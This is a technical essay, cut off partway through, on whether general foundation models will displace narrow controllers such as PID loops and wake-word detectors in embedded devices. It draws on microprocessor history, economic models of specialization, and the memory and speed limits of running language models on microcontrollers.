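# Will general foundation models displace narrow controllers in embedded systems?

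## Narrow controllers, foundation models and what displacement would mean

An embedded system is a computer built into a product to control it, such as the one in a washing machine. Most embedded systems use a microcontroller, a small, cheap computer on one chip with its own memory and with pins that connect it to sensors, switches and motors. The program stored in the device is its firmware. A home in a rich country has perhaps three dozen microcontrollers and only a few of the larger processors that run laptops and phones.

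Most of this firmware consists of narrow controllers, which are programs, rules or small trained models that each do one control or recognition task. By contrast, developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. These adapted models might take over the work of narrow controllers, much as general-purpose processors once took over from single-purpose circuits. Whether they will depends a good deal on the part of the device involved.

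### The control loop in a water heater

An electric water heater has a tank, a heating element and a temperature sensor. Older models use a mechanical switch that closes when the water cools. Newer ones use a microcontroller to bring the water to the required temperature, as Embedded Computing Design's *Smart Water Heater Design* explains. The microcontroller runs a control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring, computing a correction and acting on it:

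1. A timer signals that the next cycle is due, and the firmware reads the temperature sensor.
2. The firmware subtracts the reading from the target temperature. The difference is the error.
3. A formula turns the error into a heater power.
4. The chip switches the element on for that share of the time until the next cycle.

The usual formula is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID, which is "by far the most common control algorithm" according to the textbook chapter *PID Control*. Atmel's *AVR221* (2016), a guide for programmers of small microcontrollers, has a version that amounts to this:

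u(n) = Kp × e(n) + Ki × [e(0) + e(1) + … + e(n)] + Kd × [y(n−1) − y(n)]

u(n) is the heater power in cycle n, y(n) is the temperature reading and e(n) is the error. The three K's are the gains, fixed numbers that an engineer chooses. The proportional term responds to the present error. On its own it leaves the water slightly too cold, because the power shrinks with the error until it only replaces the heat leaking out of the tank. The integral term removes this remaining error, because the sum of past errors grows as long as the water is below the target. The derivative term lowers the power when the temperature is rising quickly, which limits overshoot.

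For illustration, suppose a 30-litre tank has a 3-kilowatt element, a target of 60°C and a control loop that runs every ten seconds. The engineer has set Kp to 5% of full power per degree of error, Ki to 0.05% per degree of accumulated error, and Kd to 20% per degree of change between readings. Someone has just finished a shower. The last reading was 51.9°C and the new one is 52.0°C, so the error is 8 degrees. Errors from earlier cycles add up to 292, and the new one brings the sum to 300.

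- Proportional term: 5 × 8 = 40%
- Integral term: 0.05 × 300 = 15%
- Derivative term: 20 × (51.9 − 52.0) = −2%

The total is 53%, so the element is on for 5.3 of the next ten seconds. The water warms by roughly a tenth of a degree, and the cycle starts again.

If someone runs a long bath, the water may cool even with the heating element at full power, and the sum of errors then grows very large. After the tap closes, the controller would keep overheating the water until the sum came down again. Atmel's program prevents this by capping the integral term.

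All this takes three multiplications and a few additions per cycle, and a modest chip running at 16 megahertz has 160 million clock ticks to do them. Choosing the gains is harder, and an engineer does it before the product ships. In one standard procedure, which Atmel describes, the engineer switches off the integral and derivative terms and raises the proportional gain until the temperature swings steadily up and down. The engineer then uses the size of that gain and the period of the swing to calculate starting values for all three terms. The manufacturer pays for this work once, however many units it sells.

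Some narrow controllers are simpler still. Renesas' *RL78/G15 Temperature Control of a Heater Using PWM* (2025) describes a sample design for a heated mug whose firmware looks up the heater power in a table instead of calculating it with a PID formula: 100% when the drink is more than 30 degrees below the target, 75% when it is more than 20 below, 50% when it is more than 10 below, and 25% when it is closer. Renesas lists the chip family as having 4 to 8 kilobytes of program memory and 1 kilobyte of working memory.

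### Small trained recognizers

Engineers train small models for tasks that nobody can reduce to a short formula, such as recognizing a spoken word. A wake-word detector, for example, listens continuously for one phrase and switches on the rest of the device when it hears it. The firmware cuts the sound into short slices and measures the strength of each slice in up to a few dozen frequency bands. A small neural network turns this grid of numbers into a score for each word it was trained on, and the firmware acts on the best match.

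*End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting* (Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that recognize ten command words on microcontrollers. The networks had between about 4,600 and 56,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which take up 5 to 56 kilobytes at one byte each. Extra size improves performance very little on a task this small. One of the paper's own designs, with 14,400 parameters, scored 92.4% on a measure that combines missed words and false alarms, while a network nearly four times as large scored 92.9% with the same input.

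Other recognizers are somewhat larger. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) defines four standard test models for microcontrollers: a 52.5-kilobyte keyword spotter, a 96-kilobyte image classifier, a 270-kilobyte detector of abnormal machine sounds, and a 325-kilobyte model that detects whether a person is in the picture. The three keyword spotters in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) range from 115 to 659 kilobytes, and the code to run them adds about 79 kilobytes on one of the two chips tested. Models on these devices thus normally take up tens to hundreds of kilobytes, and a larger one may have to run elsewhere. Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, runs one wake-word model on small voice devices, but another is too large for them and has to run on a server in the home.

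### Foundation models and how engineers adapt them

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training is generally self-supervised, which means the data itself supplies the correct answers. For example, the model learns to predict a word hidden from a sentence, so nobody needs to label millions of examples by hand. "General model" means the same thing below.

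Language models are the best-known foundation models, but there are others. *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (2025), by Wei, Hu and colleagues, describes models pretrained on unlabelled vibration or motion readings from many devices. These models matter for embedded systems because they resemble narrow controllers much more closely than chatbots do.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data from one task. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from broad sensor data and is then trained on a smaller labelled set to detect falls in one building. A developer can also adapt a language model by putting instructions in its input, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Either way, the model may keep surplus capability, meaning abilities that the device has no use for. A language model adapted to choose water temperatures can probably still write a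 letter. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted model also inherits the defects of its foundation model.

Training from scratch means training a model on one task's data alone, with no pretraining. The ten-word recognizers that Bartoli and colleagues compared needed only a public collection of recorded command words, with background noise added.

Distillation is training a small model to imitate the outputs of one or more larger ones. Those outputs can carry more information than a plain label. For example, a large recognizer might rate a recording as 90% likely to be "on" and 9% likely to be "off". The small model may be a narrow controller even when the larger model is general. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026) used a closely related method for *Oído*, a speech recognizer for a five-dollar microcontroller. They trained it partly on recordings whose transcripts a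 larger model had regenerated.

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and energy. In the simplest 8-bit scheme, the engineer finds the largest parameter in a group, divides it by 127 to get a step size, and stores every parameter as a whole number of steps. If the largest is 0.635, the step is 0.005, and a parameter of 0.123 becomes 25 steps, or 0.125. The rounding reduces accuracy, though often only slightly. The keyword spotter of Banbury and colleagues went from 92.2% to 91.6%. *Oído* has 13 million parameters and takes up 14.0 megabytes at 8 bits and 8.3 at 4 bits. The saving is less than half because Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez kept some layers at 8 bits. *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* (2026) describes a larger model, with 65.7 million parameters stored at 2 and 4 bits.

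Those two recognizers are hundreds of times larger than a typical wake-word detector, and they transcribe free speech, whereas older designs recognized only a fixed list of commands. They are still narrow controllers because they only turn speech into text. A large model on a small chip is therefore not necessarily a step towards general models.

### Four things displacement could mean

Displacement means that a general model takes over work that a narrow controller did at a stated layer of the device. A prototype shows only that this is possible. Displacement happens only when manufacturers ship the general model and drop the narrow code it replaces, so a model that just adds a new feature doesn't count. In the water heater, displacement could occur in four places.

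In the most literal sense, displacement means that the general model runs the control loop. It receives the temperature every ten seconds and sets the heater power, with no PID formula underneath. Good evidence would be a product, or at least a controlled trial, in which the model's output goes straight to the heating element, arrives on time in every cycle, and holds the temperature as well as a properly tuned PID controller, including after a sudden draw of hot water. A demonstration in which the model picks a target temperature and ordinary firmware reaches it would not count.

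That demonstration belongs to the supervisory layer, the software that interprets requests and chooses targets or modes for the control loop below it to carry out. A user tells the heater that two guests will want showers at seven, and the model raises the target to 60°C at a quarter past six. The narrow controllers at risk in this layer are timers, schedules, menu logic and recognizers with fixed command lists. They will have been displaced if new products leave them out. Sales of heaters with a conversational feature would be weak evidence of displacement if the heaters still contain the old schedule code and most owners still use the buttons.

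A general model can also run in the cloud, with the device calling it over the network. Voice products often work this way already. A wake-word detector on the device opens the connection, and servers handle the speech that follows. One could identify such a case by checking what the device transmits and what stops working when the connection drops. Unlike a model inside the device, a cloud model lets the microcontroller stay as small as before, but the manufacturer takes on a cost that, as Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez point out, lasts for the lifetime of every unit.

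The cloud case overlaps with the supervisory one because a remote model may well choose the target, so it helps to consider both what a product's model does and where it runs. The model can also run on a nearby phone instead of on the device or in the cloud. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable* (Tussa, Heredia and Roy, 2025) describes an ear-mounted assistant that relies on the owner's phone. A small detector on the earpiece's microcontroller listens for the wake phrase. On the phone, a simple text classifier sorts each request into one of four types, and only conversational requests reach a language model with a billion parameters. "Take a photo" goes directly to the earpiece. So even with a general model available, the designers used narrow models to detect the wake phrase and sort requests. The assistant is a research prototype, but this division of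 labour seems natural for devices with small batteries and users who expect quick responses.

Lastly, engineers may use a general model only at design time, to make a narrow controller. The model might write the water heater's firmware, propose the PID gains or produce training data, but the finished heater would contain no general model. Tussa and colleagues did something similar for their wake phrase. They had a commercial speech synthesizer speak it in about 50 voices and re-recorded the results through the earpiece's own microphone, so they got several hundred clips without needing many human speakers. A synthesizer is not clearly a foundation model, but a general model could do the same job. Inspecting products would not reveal this kind of use, so the evidence has to come from the engineering hours and cost of development, and from comparisons of controllers that teams built with and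 without the model's help.

Using a general model to design controllers displaces engineering work, and it may well keep narrow controllers in products for longer. If the model makes a tailored controller cheap to build, a manufacturer has less reason to put the model itself in the device.

### Low-stakes devices

Arguments for putting general models in everyday products usually start with devices whose mistakes seem to matter little. A device is low-stakes if failing at its ordinary task causes the user only inconvenience or a small expense, provided its safety functions still work. A safety function is the part of a device that must work to prevent injury or fire. A water heater is low-stakes as long as something independent of the firmware, such as a thermal fuse, cuts the power when the tank overheats, because a bad controller can then cause nothing worse than a cold shower or a high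 bill.

The proviso matters because a trivial task can involve dangerous hardware. The heated mug warms a drink to 70°C at most, yet Renesas warns engineers who adapt the design about burns and fire, and the firmware shuts the heater off above 80°C until someone resets it. That emergency stop is in the same small program as the table of power levels. A manufacturer that replaced the whole program with a general model would give the model the safety function as well as the temperature control, perhaps unintentionally.

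A network connection also adds to the harm a device can do. Besides leaving a room dark when it fails, a lamp on the home Wi-Fi may give an intruder a way to reach other equipment. Wei and colleagues note that because connected devices usually share a network, one compromised device can put the security of the entire system at risk. The definition above covers only a device's own task, so a connected product can meet it and still endanger things unrelated to that task.

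## Why general-purpose processors replaced fixed circuits, and whether the pattern carries over

Until the 1970s, engineers who wanted electronics to control a machine usually designed a circuit for that one purpose. Now they nearly always buy a general-purpose chip, such as the microcontroller in a water heater, and write a program for it. This change was in the hardware beneath both the control loop and the supervisory layer, so it cannot settle which software will run there. Still, it is the main precedent for expecting general models to spread through everyday devices.

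### From Busicom's calculator to the microcontroller

In April 1969 Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, asked Intel, then a young maker of memory chips, to build a set of custom chips for a new desktop model. Intel's *Announcing a New Era of Integrated Electronics* puts the number of chips at twelve, while *History of 4004*, by Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, who designed the eventual product, puts it at seven. Either number was a problem because Intel had only two designers, as Mazor (1995) recalls in *The History of the Microcomputer*. The chips also needed so many connections to each other that their packages would be large and expensive.

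Busicom's design was already partly programmable. It kept instructions in a memory chip, so that one set of chips could serve printing calculators, billing machines and cash registers. But the instructions were complex, and the other chips had circuits for particular jobs such as decimal arithmetic and printer control. Ted Hoff, Intel's liaison to Busicom, proposed replacing each complex instruction with a short routine of very simple ones. A single processor chip, the 4004, would fetch these from memory and carry them out one at a time. The program would then contain everything specific to calculators. The planned processor needed 80 microseconds per digit to add two numbers, so a ten-digit sum would take less than a thousandth of a second. A person at a keyboard would not have noticed a faster circuit.

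Busicom's managers chose Intel's proposal in October 1969, and Intel had a working 4004 in January 1971. Without the optional square-root function, the finished calculator contained ten chips but only four designs, so the general approach saved more on design work than on parts.

By then, handheld calculators at $150 were undercutting Busicom's $1,000 desktop machines, according to Hackaday's *Inventing the Microprocessor* (2018), and Busicom wanted a lower price for its chips. In May 1971 Intel returned Busicom's $60,000 investment in exchange for the right to sell the 4004 for anything except calculators. Intel began advertising the chip that November, at about $60 for the processor alone.

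*The Intel 4004 Microprocessor* (Aspray, 1997) quotes an economic explanation that Hoff and Intel's president, Robert Noyce, later gave for the microprocessor's rapid acceptance, which they thought was "in many ways predetermined". As circuits became more complex, they argued, the industry would need more designs than its designers could produce. Each design would also sell fewer copies, so fewer units would share the growing fixed cost of design and testing. A general chip avoids both problems because many customers buy the same design.

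Aspray disagrees. A researcher at Sharp, another Japanese calculator maker, suggested something similar in 1968, but most of her colleagues preferred to keep adding functions to calculators, and their manager sided with them. Sharp's American supplier, Rockwell, then refused to make such chips because its existing ones were very profitable. The shortage of designers was real, but Noyce and Hoff themselves listed other possible solutions, including computer-aided design.

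The price had to fall much further before general chips could spread to cheap products. In 1974 Texas Instruments announced the TMS1000, a family of microcontrollers that cost about $2 each in volume. According to James (2026) on the electronics site All About Circuits, it replaced a cluster of chips that typically included a small processor or fixed sequencer, separate memories, and extra logic for reading inputs and driving outputs. The original version had 1,024 bytes of program memory and 32 bytes of working memory. Customers sent in a finished program, and Texas Instruments built it into the chips during manufacture. The setup was expensive but each additional chip was cheap, which suited products that sold more than a few thousand units a year.

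By 1979 the company was selling about 26 million of these chips a year. They went into burglar alarms, garage door openers and toys, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*. In 1976 Intel and Mostek introduced 8-bit microcontrollers, which handle data in larger pieces, for more demanding work in cars and computer accessories. One of Intel's versions had memory that customers could program themselves, which made microcontrollers practical for prototypes and small production runs too.

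Manufacturers that adopted general chips did not necessarily adopt powerful ones. The Swiss company EM Microelectronic was still selling a 4-bit microcontroller in 2026, more than half a century after the 4004. Larger processors long ago took over most of the work that 4-bit chips once did, but some coffee makers, remote controls and alarms have never needed anything better.

### The argument that AI will converge in the same way

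Liron (2023) makes the clearest argument from this precedent in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. A machine is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can. Liron calls an AI "goal-complete" if it can take any goal as input and choose actions that effectively achieve it.

In the post, Liron explains that a game is a set of instructions for processing information, and a general chip can follow any such set. Someone looking at the arcade game *Breakout* in 1976 might have wrongly concluded that every game would always need its own circuit, because the *Breakout* circuit board could play only *Breakout*. Word processors, music players and ovens turned out to involve information processing too. A microwave oven now has a chip that can run any program, and the installed program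 makes the chip an oven timer. Liron points out that an electric toothbrush has the same two-level design as the computer that guided the Apollo moon landings.

On this view, AI will go the same way. Today's specialized programs are clumsy ways of bringing about desired outcomes, just as *Breakout*'s board was a clumsy way of processing information, and they will be replaced by one kind of general system that people give different goals. In a comment, Liron compares the coming combination of a "goal engine" and "steering code" to that of a computer and its software. The post is mainly about the dangers of very capable AI and mentions appliances only as the precedent. But if the argument is right, a water heater might one day contain a general model and a written instruction to keep the water at 60°C.

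Turing-completeness explains less of the history than the post suggests. Alan Turing had shown that a universal machine was possible before John von Neumann described a stored-program computer in 1945. Yet garage door openers got processors only in the 1970s, when a good enough chip cost a couple of dollars. The theory shows that a general chip can replace a fixed digital circuit, but whether anyone would want to replace one depended on prices and on how much performance the product needed.

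Goal-completeness is also a less precise concept than Turing-completeness. One commenter cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all optimization methods do equally well when averaged over every possible goal, so that a random action generator is as good as a superintelligence. Liron replied that most possible computations are just as pointless, and that the useful distinction is between systems that succeed on a wide range of realistic goals and systems that don't. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes goal-completeness a matter of degree. A Turing-complete chip with enough memory reproduces the output of a fixed digital circuit exactly, so the designer gives up only speed and energy efficiency. A general model that replaces a PID formula has no such guarantee, and its output may be slightly off or occasionally wrong.

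### The reliability reply

A computer engineer who had worked on both microcontrollers and AI chips raised a related objection in a comment on Liron's post. The engineer argued that manufacturers could use a processor for a trivial job because logic gates, the tiny switching circuits in every digital chip, are cheap and extremely reliable. A microcontroller performs thousands of steps that a simple timer circuit would not need, which does no harm as long as practically none of them fail. If gates were less reliable, engineers would use as few as possible. In the engineer's view, AI models are not this reliable, so engineers will keep them out of important control jobs until they are measurably better.

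Liron answered that a microcontroller and a fixed circuit board get their reliability from the same electronic components, so switching to general chips barely reduced reliability. The switch may even have improved it, since a program is often easier to get right than a complicated circuit, and software can check itself and recover from faults. Liron expected a goal-complete AI to be at least as reliable as a narrow one at the same task. Liron later accepted that the analogy would fail if some component specific to general AI were unreliable, but saw no reason to expect this.

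Liron is probably right about the history, but the point about shared components supports the engineer's case more than Liron's. General chips could be as reliable as fixed circuits because both consisted of the same gates doing the same kind of thing. A general model also runs on reliable gates, but its mistakes come from what it learned in training, and flawless hardware will reproduce them.

The engineer was describing the AI of 2023, and models have become far more capable since. How reliable they need to be depends on the layer, and the engineer's objection is much stronger for the control loop than for the supervisory layer, which interprets requests. The water heater in the earlier example runs its control loop every ten seconds, or about 3.2 million times a year. A model that made one serious mistake in 100,000 decisions would make about 32 a year. Most would be harmless, because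 ten seconds at the wrong power changes the tank's temperature by a quarter of a degree at most, but a mistake that persisted from one cycle to the next could leave the water cold or scalding. In the supervisory layer, the same model might handle ten requests a day and make its first serious mistake after 27 years, on average.

The engineer said that a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that runs a full operating system, cost about $5, but that their teams used a microcontroller wherever they could because it was simpler, more reliable and $3 cheaper. The engineer expected companies to treat general AI similarly, making it narrow again before putting it in a product by distilling the model, restricting its inputs and freezing its parameters. Liron agreed that people would sometimes save money with a narrower AI, and even expected goal-complete AI to design hardware for specific problems. The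 two disagreed mainly about what would happen if many capable models could act together, a question for the discussion of oversight.

### A general chip in a narrow device

The history also supports the argument less strongly than it seems to, because devices built with general-purpose chips still had narrow behaviour. The TMS1000 in a garage door opener could in principle have run a burglar alarm, but Texas Instruments had built a single program into it at the factory that no one could change, so the opener did only what earlier openers had done. The benefits of generality went to the chip maker, which could sell one design to many customers, and to appliance makers, which could write a program instead of designing a circuit.

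A general model inside a device would be different, because instructing it to do one job does not remove its other capabilities. Those capabilities have security consequences that did not arise with the garage door opener.

The 4004 replaced several chips that each needed their own design and production set-up, whereas the narrow controller in a modern water heater is only firmware on a chip that is already general-purpose. Putting a general model in the control loop would add a second general layer on top of the microcontroller, and would save the manufacturer only the one-off cost of writing and testing the firmware.

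The closest modern counterpart to the general chip may therefore be a model that engineers use at design time. Like the TMS1000 before it was programmed, such a model can serve any product, but the controller that leaves the factory does one job. The shortage of designers that Noyce and Hoff described also has a parallel here, because a general model that writes narrow controllers is a form of the computer-aided design they listed as an alternative. A cloud model that receives fixed instructions from an appliance maker is a looser match. It is general and widely shared, like the chip, but it stays general while the customer uses it.

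### The universal home motor

General-purpose technologies do not always win. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes one that lost, the universal "home motor." In the 1910s, electric motors had become small enough for household appliances but were still expensive. A sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35 in 1917, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton Beach offered a home motor for $11.50, which a household could attach to the various hand-powered appliances it already owned.

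Manufacturers built a different motor into each appliance. If motors had developed as processors did, every appliance might eventually have come with the same standard one. The home motor's attachments drew between 41 and 70 watts. A century later, a handheld fan used 4 watts, a sewing machine 100, a stand mixer 500 and a blender 1,400. A motor strong enough for the blender would be far too large and expensive for the fan.

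Thompson and Spanuth attribute the different outcomes mainly to the rate of improvement. If motor performance per dollar had grown quickly enough, one motor could have been powerful enough for a blender and cheap enough for a fan. This explanation seems right but incomplete. Households also bought the home motor to share one costly part among several appliances, an appeal that processors did not need and that mattered less once a motor of the right size was cheap.

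A shared AI model, on a phone or in the cloud, could be in a similar position. Sharing a model makes sense as long as a capable one is too expensive to put in each device. If small models become cheap, manufacturers may build them in, and they will then have a reason to choose one that suits the product, as appliance makers did with motors.

### When specialization pays

Thompson and Spanuth built a simple model of the choice between a universal and a specialized processor to explain when customers leave a general technology. A universal processor, such as a laptop's main processor, runs any program. A specialized one is faster for some kinds of calculation because its designers can make compromises that would hurt other kinds. For example, one graphics processor in their comparison ran at about a third of the clock speed of a universal processor but performed 3,584 calculations at once instead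 of 28. Performing more calculations at once helps only if the work divides into many similar pieces.

The specialized chip is faster at first but costs more, because fewer buyers share its design cost. Universal chips meanwhile keep improving. A buyer can therefore spend the same money on one specialized chip or on a series of universal ones, each better than the last. The symbols are:

- P_s: the performance of the specialized chip, which stays constant
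- P_u: the performance of a universal chip at the start
- r: the growth rate of universal performance, equal to ln(1 + annual improvement)
- m: the number of years a buyer keeps each universal chip
- k: the cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind
- TFC: the total fixed cost of developing the specialized chip
- N: the number of specialized chips produced
- T: the number of years over which the two options cost the same

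The condition follows in three steps:

1. Over T years, the specialized chip delivers a total of P_s × T.
2. Universal performance after t years is P_u × e^(rt). Adding this up over T years gives P_u × (e^(rT) − 1)/r.
3. Specialization pays if its total is at least as large. Dividing both totals by P_u × T gives the condition:

P_s/P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

The left side is the speed-up from specialization. To find T, Thompson and Spanuth assume that fixed costs add another k to the cost of each universal chip, for a total of 2k. A specialized chip costs k plus its share of the development cost, TFC/N. If sellers apply the same markup to both, the price of one specialized chip buys (k + TFC/N)/(2k) universal chips. The buyer keeps each of those for m years, so:

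T = (m/2) × (1 + TFC/(kN))

They put the manufacturing cost per chip, k, at about $50, the total development cost, TFC, at $30 million, and the life of a universal chip, m, at 4 years. If a company makes 83,000 specialized chips, each costs $361 to develop and $50 to manufacture, a total of $411, against $100 for a universal chip. The money for one specialized chip would buy 4.1 universal ones, which would last 16.5 years if used one after another. In the early 2000s universal processors gave 48% more performance per dollar each year, so r is 0.392. The right side of the condition then comes to about 98, so with 83,000 units, specialization paid only if it made the task roughly 100 times faster.

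By 2008–2013 the annual improvement had dropped to 8%, and the number of chips needed fell sharply:

| Speed-up from specialization | Chips needed at 48% improvement a year | Chips needed at 8% improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

At 83,000 chips, a product that once needed a hundredfold speed-up now needed only a twofold one. The estimates for the smallest volumes call for some caution. With 15,000 chips, each specialized chip costs as much as 20 universal ones, so the comparison runs over 82 years, which is longer than any product lasts and too long to forecast processor improvement. The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact thresholds.

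The basic calculation also leaves out the cost of rewriting software for a new chip. At Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 per line, rewriting a 100,000-line program adds about $1 million to the fixed cost. This deters companies from switching to specialized chips, and from returning to general-purpose ones later.

### Specialized hardware since 2018

Specialization was already well advanced when Thompson and Spanuth wrote their draft. General-purpose circuits took up less than a fifth of the area of an iPhone's main chip, and Google had designed its own processor for neural networks. Thompson and Spanuth expected the decline of general-purpose processors to reinforce itself, because each customer who left would reduce the money available for improving the processors and so push others to leave. The published version, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021),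 reached the same conclusion.

The predicted move to specialized hardware has largely happened. Graphics processors and other AI chips now do most of the computing for large AI models. Google has released several more generations of its AI processor, and Amazon and Microsoft have designed their own. In 2020 Apple began replacing Intel's processors in its Macs with chips that include dedicated circuits for graphics and neural networks. The trend has also reached embedded systems. In 2024 STMicroelectronics introduced a microcontroller with a built-in neural accelerator. But all these systems still use general-purpose processors to run the operating system or firmware and to send suitable work to the specialized parts.

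Neural accelerators specialize in the arithmetic that nearly every neural network needs, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The same accelerator can run a wake-word detector or, if it has enough memory, a language model. Hardware has therefore become more specialized while AI models have become more general. A neural accelerator in a washing machine would be weak evidence about whether the machine runs a narrow model or a general one.

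### What carries over to AI models

Thompson and Spanuth's condition also applies, loosely, to the choice between a narrow controller and a general model. Suppose the two cost the same and the buyer would replace the general option after four years, so T is 4. If general technology improves by 8% a year, the narrow option has to start out only 1.2 times as good to be worth choosing. If it improves by 48% a year, the narrow option has to start out 2.4 times as good. AI models improve much faster than processors ever did, and if their performance per dollar tripled every year, the narrow option would have to start out 18 times as good. By this estimate, general models have an even stronger advantage than general chips had.

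But the calculation depends on whether the buyer receives the improvements. A water heater keeps the same processor and memory after it is sold, perhaps for ten years or more. The manufacturer may send out a better model of the same size, but not one that needs more memory than the heater has. If the installed model doesn't improve, r is zero and the required advantage falls to 1, so any narrow controller that is even slightly better for the price is the better choice. A cloud provider can replace its model without touching the heater, and a model on the owner's phone improves whenever the owner buys a new phone. Rapid progress therefore favours general models outside the device more than those inside it, although manufacturers can still use better models each time they design a new product.

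Thompson and Spanuth's formula is also difficult to carry over because it counts every increase in performance as a benefit. That is sensible for a data centre that always has more work to do, but a control loop that already holds the water within a degree of its target has little left to gain. The command-word recognizers that Bartoli and colleagues compared were near this point too. Where both options do the job well enough, designers will choose the cheaper one, however quickly the other improves. The survival of the 4-bit microcontroller is an example.

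Performance is much further from its ceiling in the supervisory layer. A menu or fixed list of commands handles only the requests its designers foresaw, and the owner has to translate anything else into settings. Better language understanding would improve this layer, and future models would probably improve it further. The processor precedent is therefore most relevant here, particularly when the model runs on a phone or in the cloud.

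Even there, the existing software has an advantage that fixed circuits lacked in the early 1970s. Electronic calculators were still new, and manufacturers expected each model to last two years at most, so they were redesigning their products anyway. An appliance maker today usually has firmware it has already paid for, tested and sold in earlier models. Reusing that firmware costs little, whereas a general model needs a new round of integration and testing before it can save the company anything.

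## What it costs to run a general model inside a device

A general model needs new integration and testing, and more memory and electrical power than most appliances have. AI is getting cheaper very quickly, but the published figures are for models that run in data centres, and only part of the decline applies to the hardware in a water heater. Most of the evidence on cost concerns the supervisory layer, where a language model might interpret a few requests a day.

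### How fast prices are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and game-playing has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

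The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Models have been able to interpret simple household requests for years, so the slower rate is probably the better guide for appliances.

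*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes it to competition between sellers, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the paper considered only open models, which any company can download and sell access to, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall, due to better algorithms, was about 3-fold a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

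Unlike competition between cloud companies, better algorithms can reduce the cost of the parts needed to run a model in a water heater, because they have repeatedly let small models match older, larger ones. In Epoch AI's historical price records, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% on a broad multiple-choice exam in 2021 and cost $60 per million tokens (words or parts of words). By September 2024, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 64% and cost 8 cents per million tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the Llama model had 3 billion, so the Llama model needed about a sixtieth of the memory. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models small enough to run on a home graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. But such a card needs more electricity than most appliances could supply to their electronics.

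Other algorithmic gains reduce calculation but not memory use. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them cheap to run in a data centre, but the computer still has to hold every parameter in memory.

Data centres also spread the cost of hardware across many users. A processor has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token it produces, but a cloud server handles many users' requests together, so one read can serve dozens of people. A heater that answered ten requests a day, at two seconds each, would use its AI hardware about 0.02% of the time, and its buyer would pay the full cost of that hardware.

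### Memory

The space that a model's parameters take up is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits each, needs 0.5 gigabytes of memory. This is about a thousand times the 512 kilobytes of working memory on the ESP32-S3, a popular microcontroller for connected devices. In practice the files are somewhat larger. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used "4-bit" format averages about 4.8 bits per parameter, which brings the total to 0.6 gigabytes.

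To avoid repeating calculations, the model also stores intermediate results in memory for each token it has read or written. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 has 16 layers and stores 1,024 numbers per token in each layer, or 16,384 in all. At 16 bits each, these take up 32 kilobytes per token, so sixteen tokens, about a dozen words, would fill the ESP32-S3's working memory even if the model itself took up no space. A thousand tokens of instructions and device settings would need 33 megabytes.

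Some ESP32-S3 boards add 8 megabytes of slower working memory and 16 megabytes of flash, the permanent storage that holds firmware. If algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year and all the gains went into making models smaller, the abilities of today's half-gigabyte model would fit into 8 megabytes in a little under four years. This estimate is optimistic because some of the gains reduce calculation without shrinking the model, and nobody knows how small a general model can get before it stops being general.

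### Speed

A model that fits may still be too slow. Since the processor has to read the parameters again for each token, the speed of the memory sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The Raspberry Pi 5 can read about 17 gigabytes a second from memory. A 3-billion-parameter model at 4.8 bits takes up 1.8 gigabytes, all of which must be read for each token, so the Pi can produce at most nine tokens a second, a little faster than most people read. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots, reads about 205 gigabytes a second and could reach 114 tokens a second with the same model.

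Real speeds are lower, and the formula leaves out the wait before the first word. The model must first process the whole request and any instructions from the manufacturer. That stage depends more on how fast the processor calculates than on its memory, so long instructions can cause a noticeable delay on a weak chip.

### A language model on a $10 microcontroller

The formula also suggests a way round the limit: reading fewer parameters for each token. In July 2026 a developer known as slvDev used this approach to run a language model with 28.9 million parameters on an ESP32-S3. *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller* (Killian, 2026) rightly described this as a feat for such a cheap chip. The largest earlier language model on comparable hardware had about 260,000 parameters, according to Circuit Digest's *ESP32-S3 Runs a 28.9-Million-Parameter LLM,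 Borrowing a Memory Trick From Google's Gemma*.

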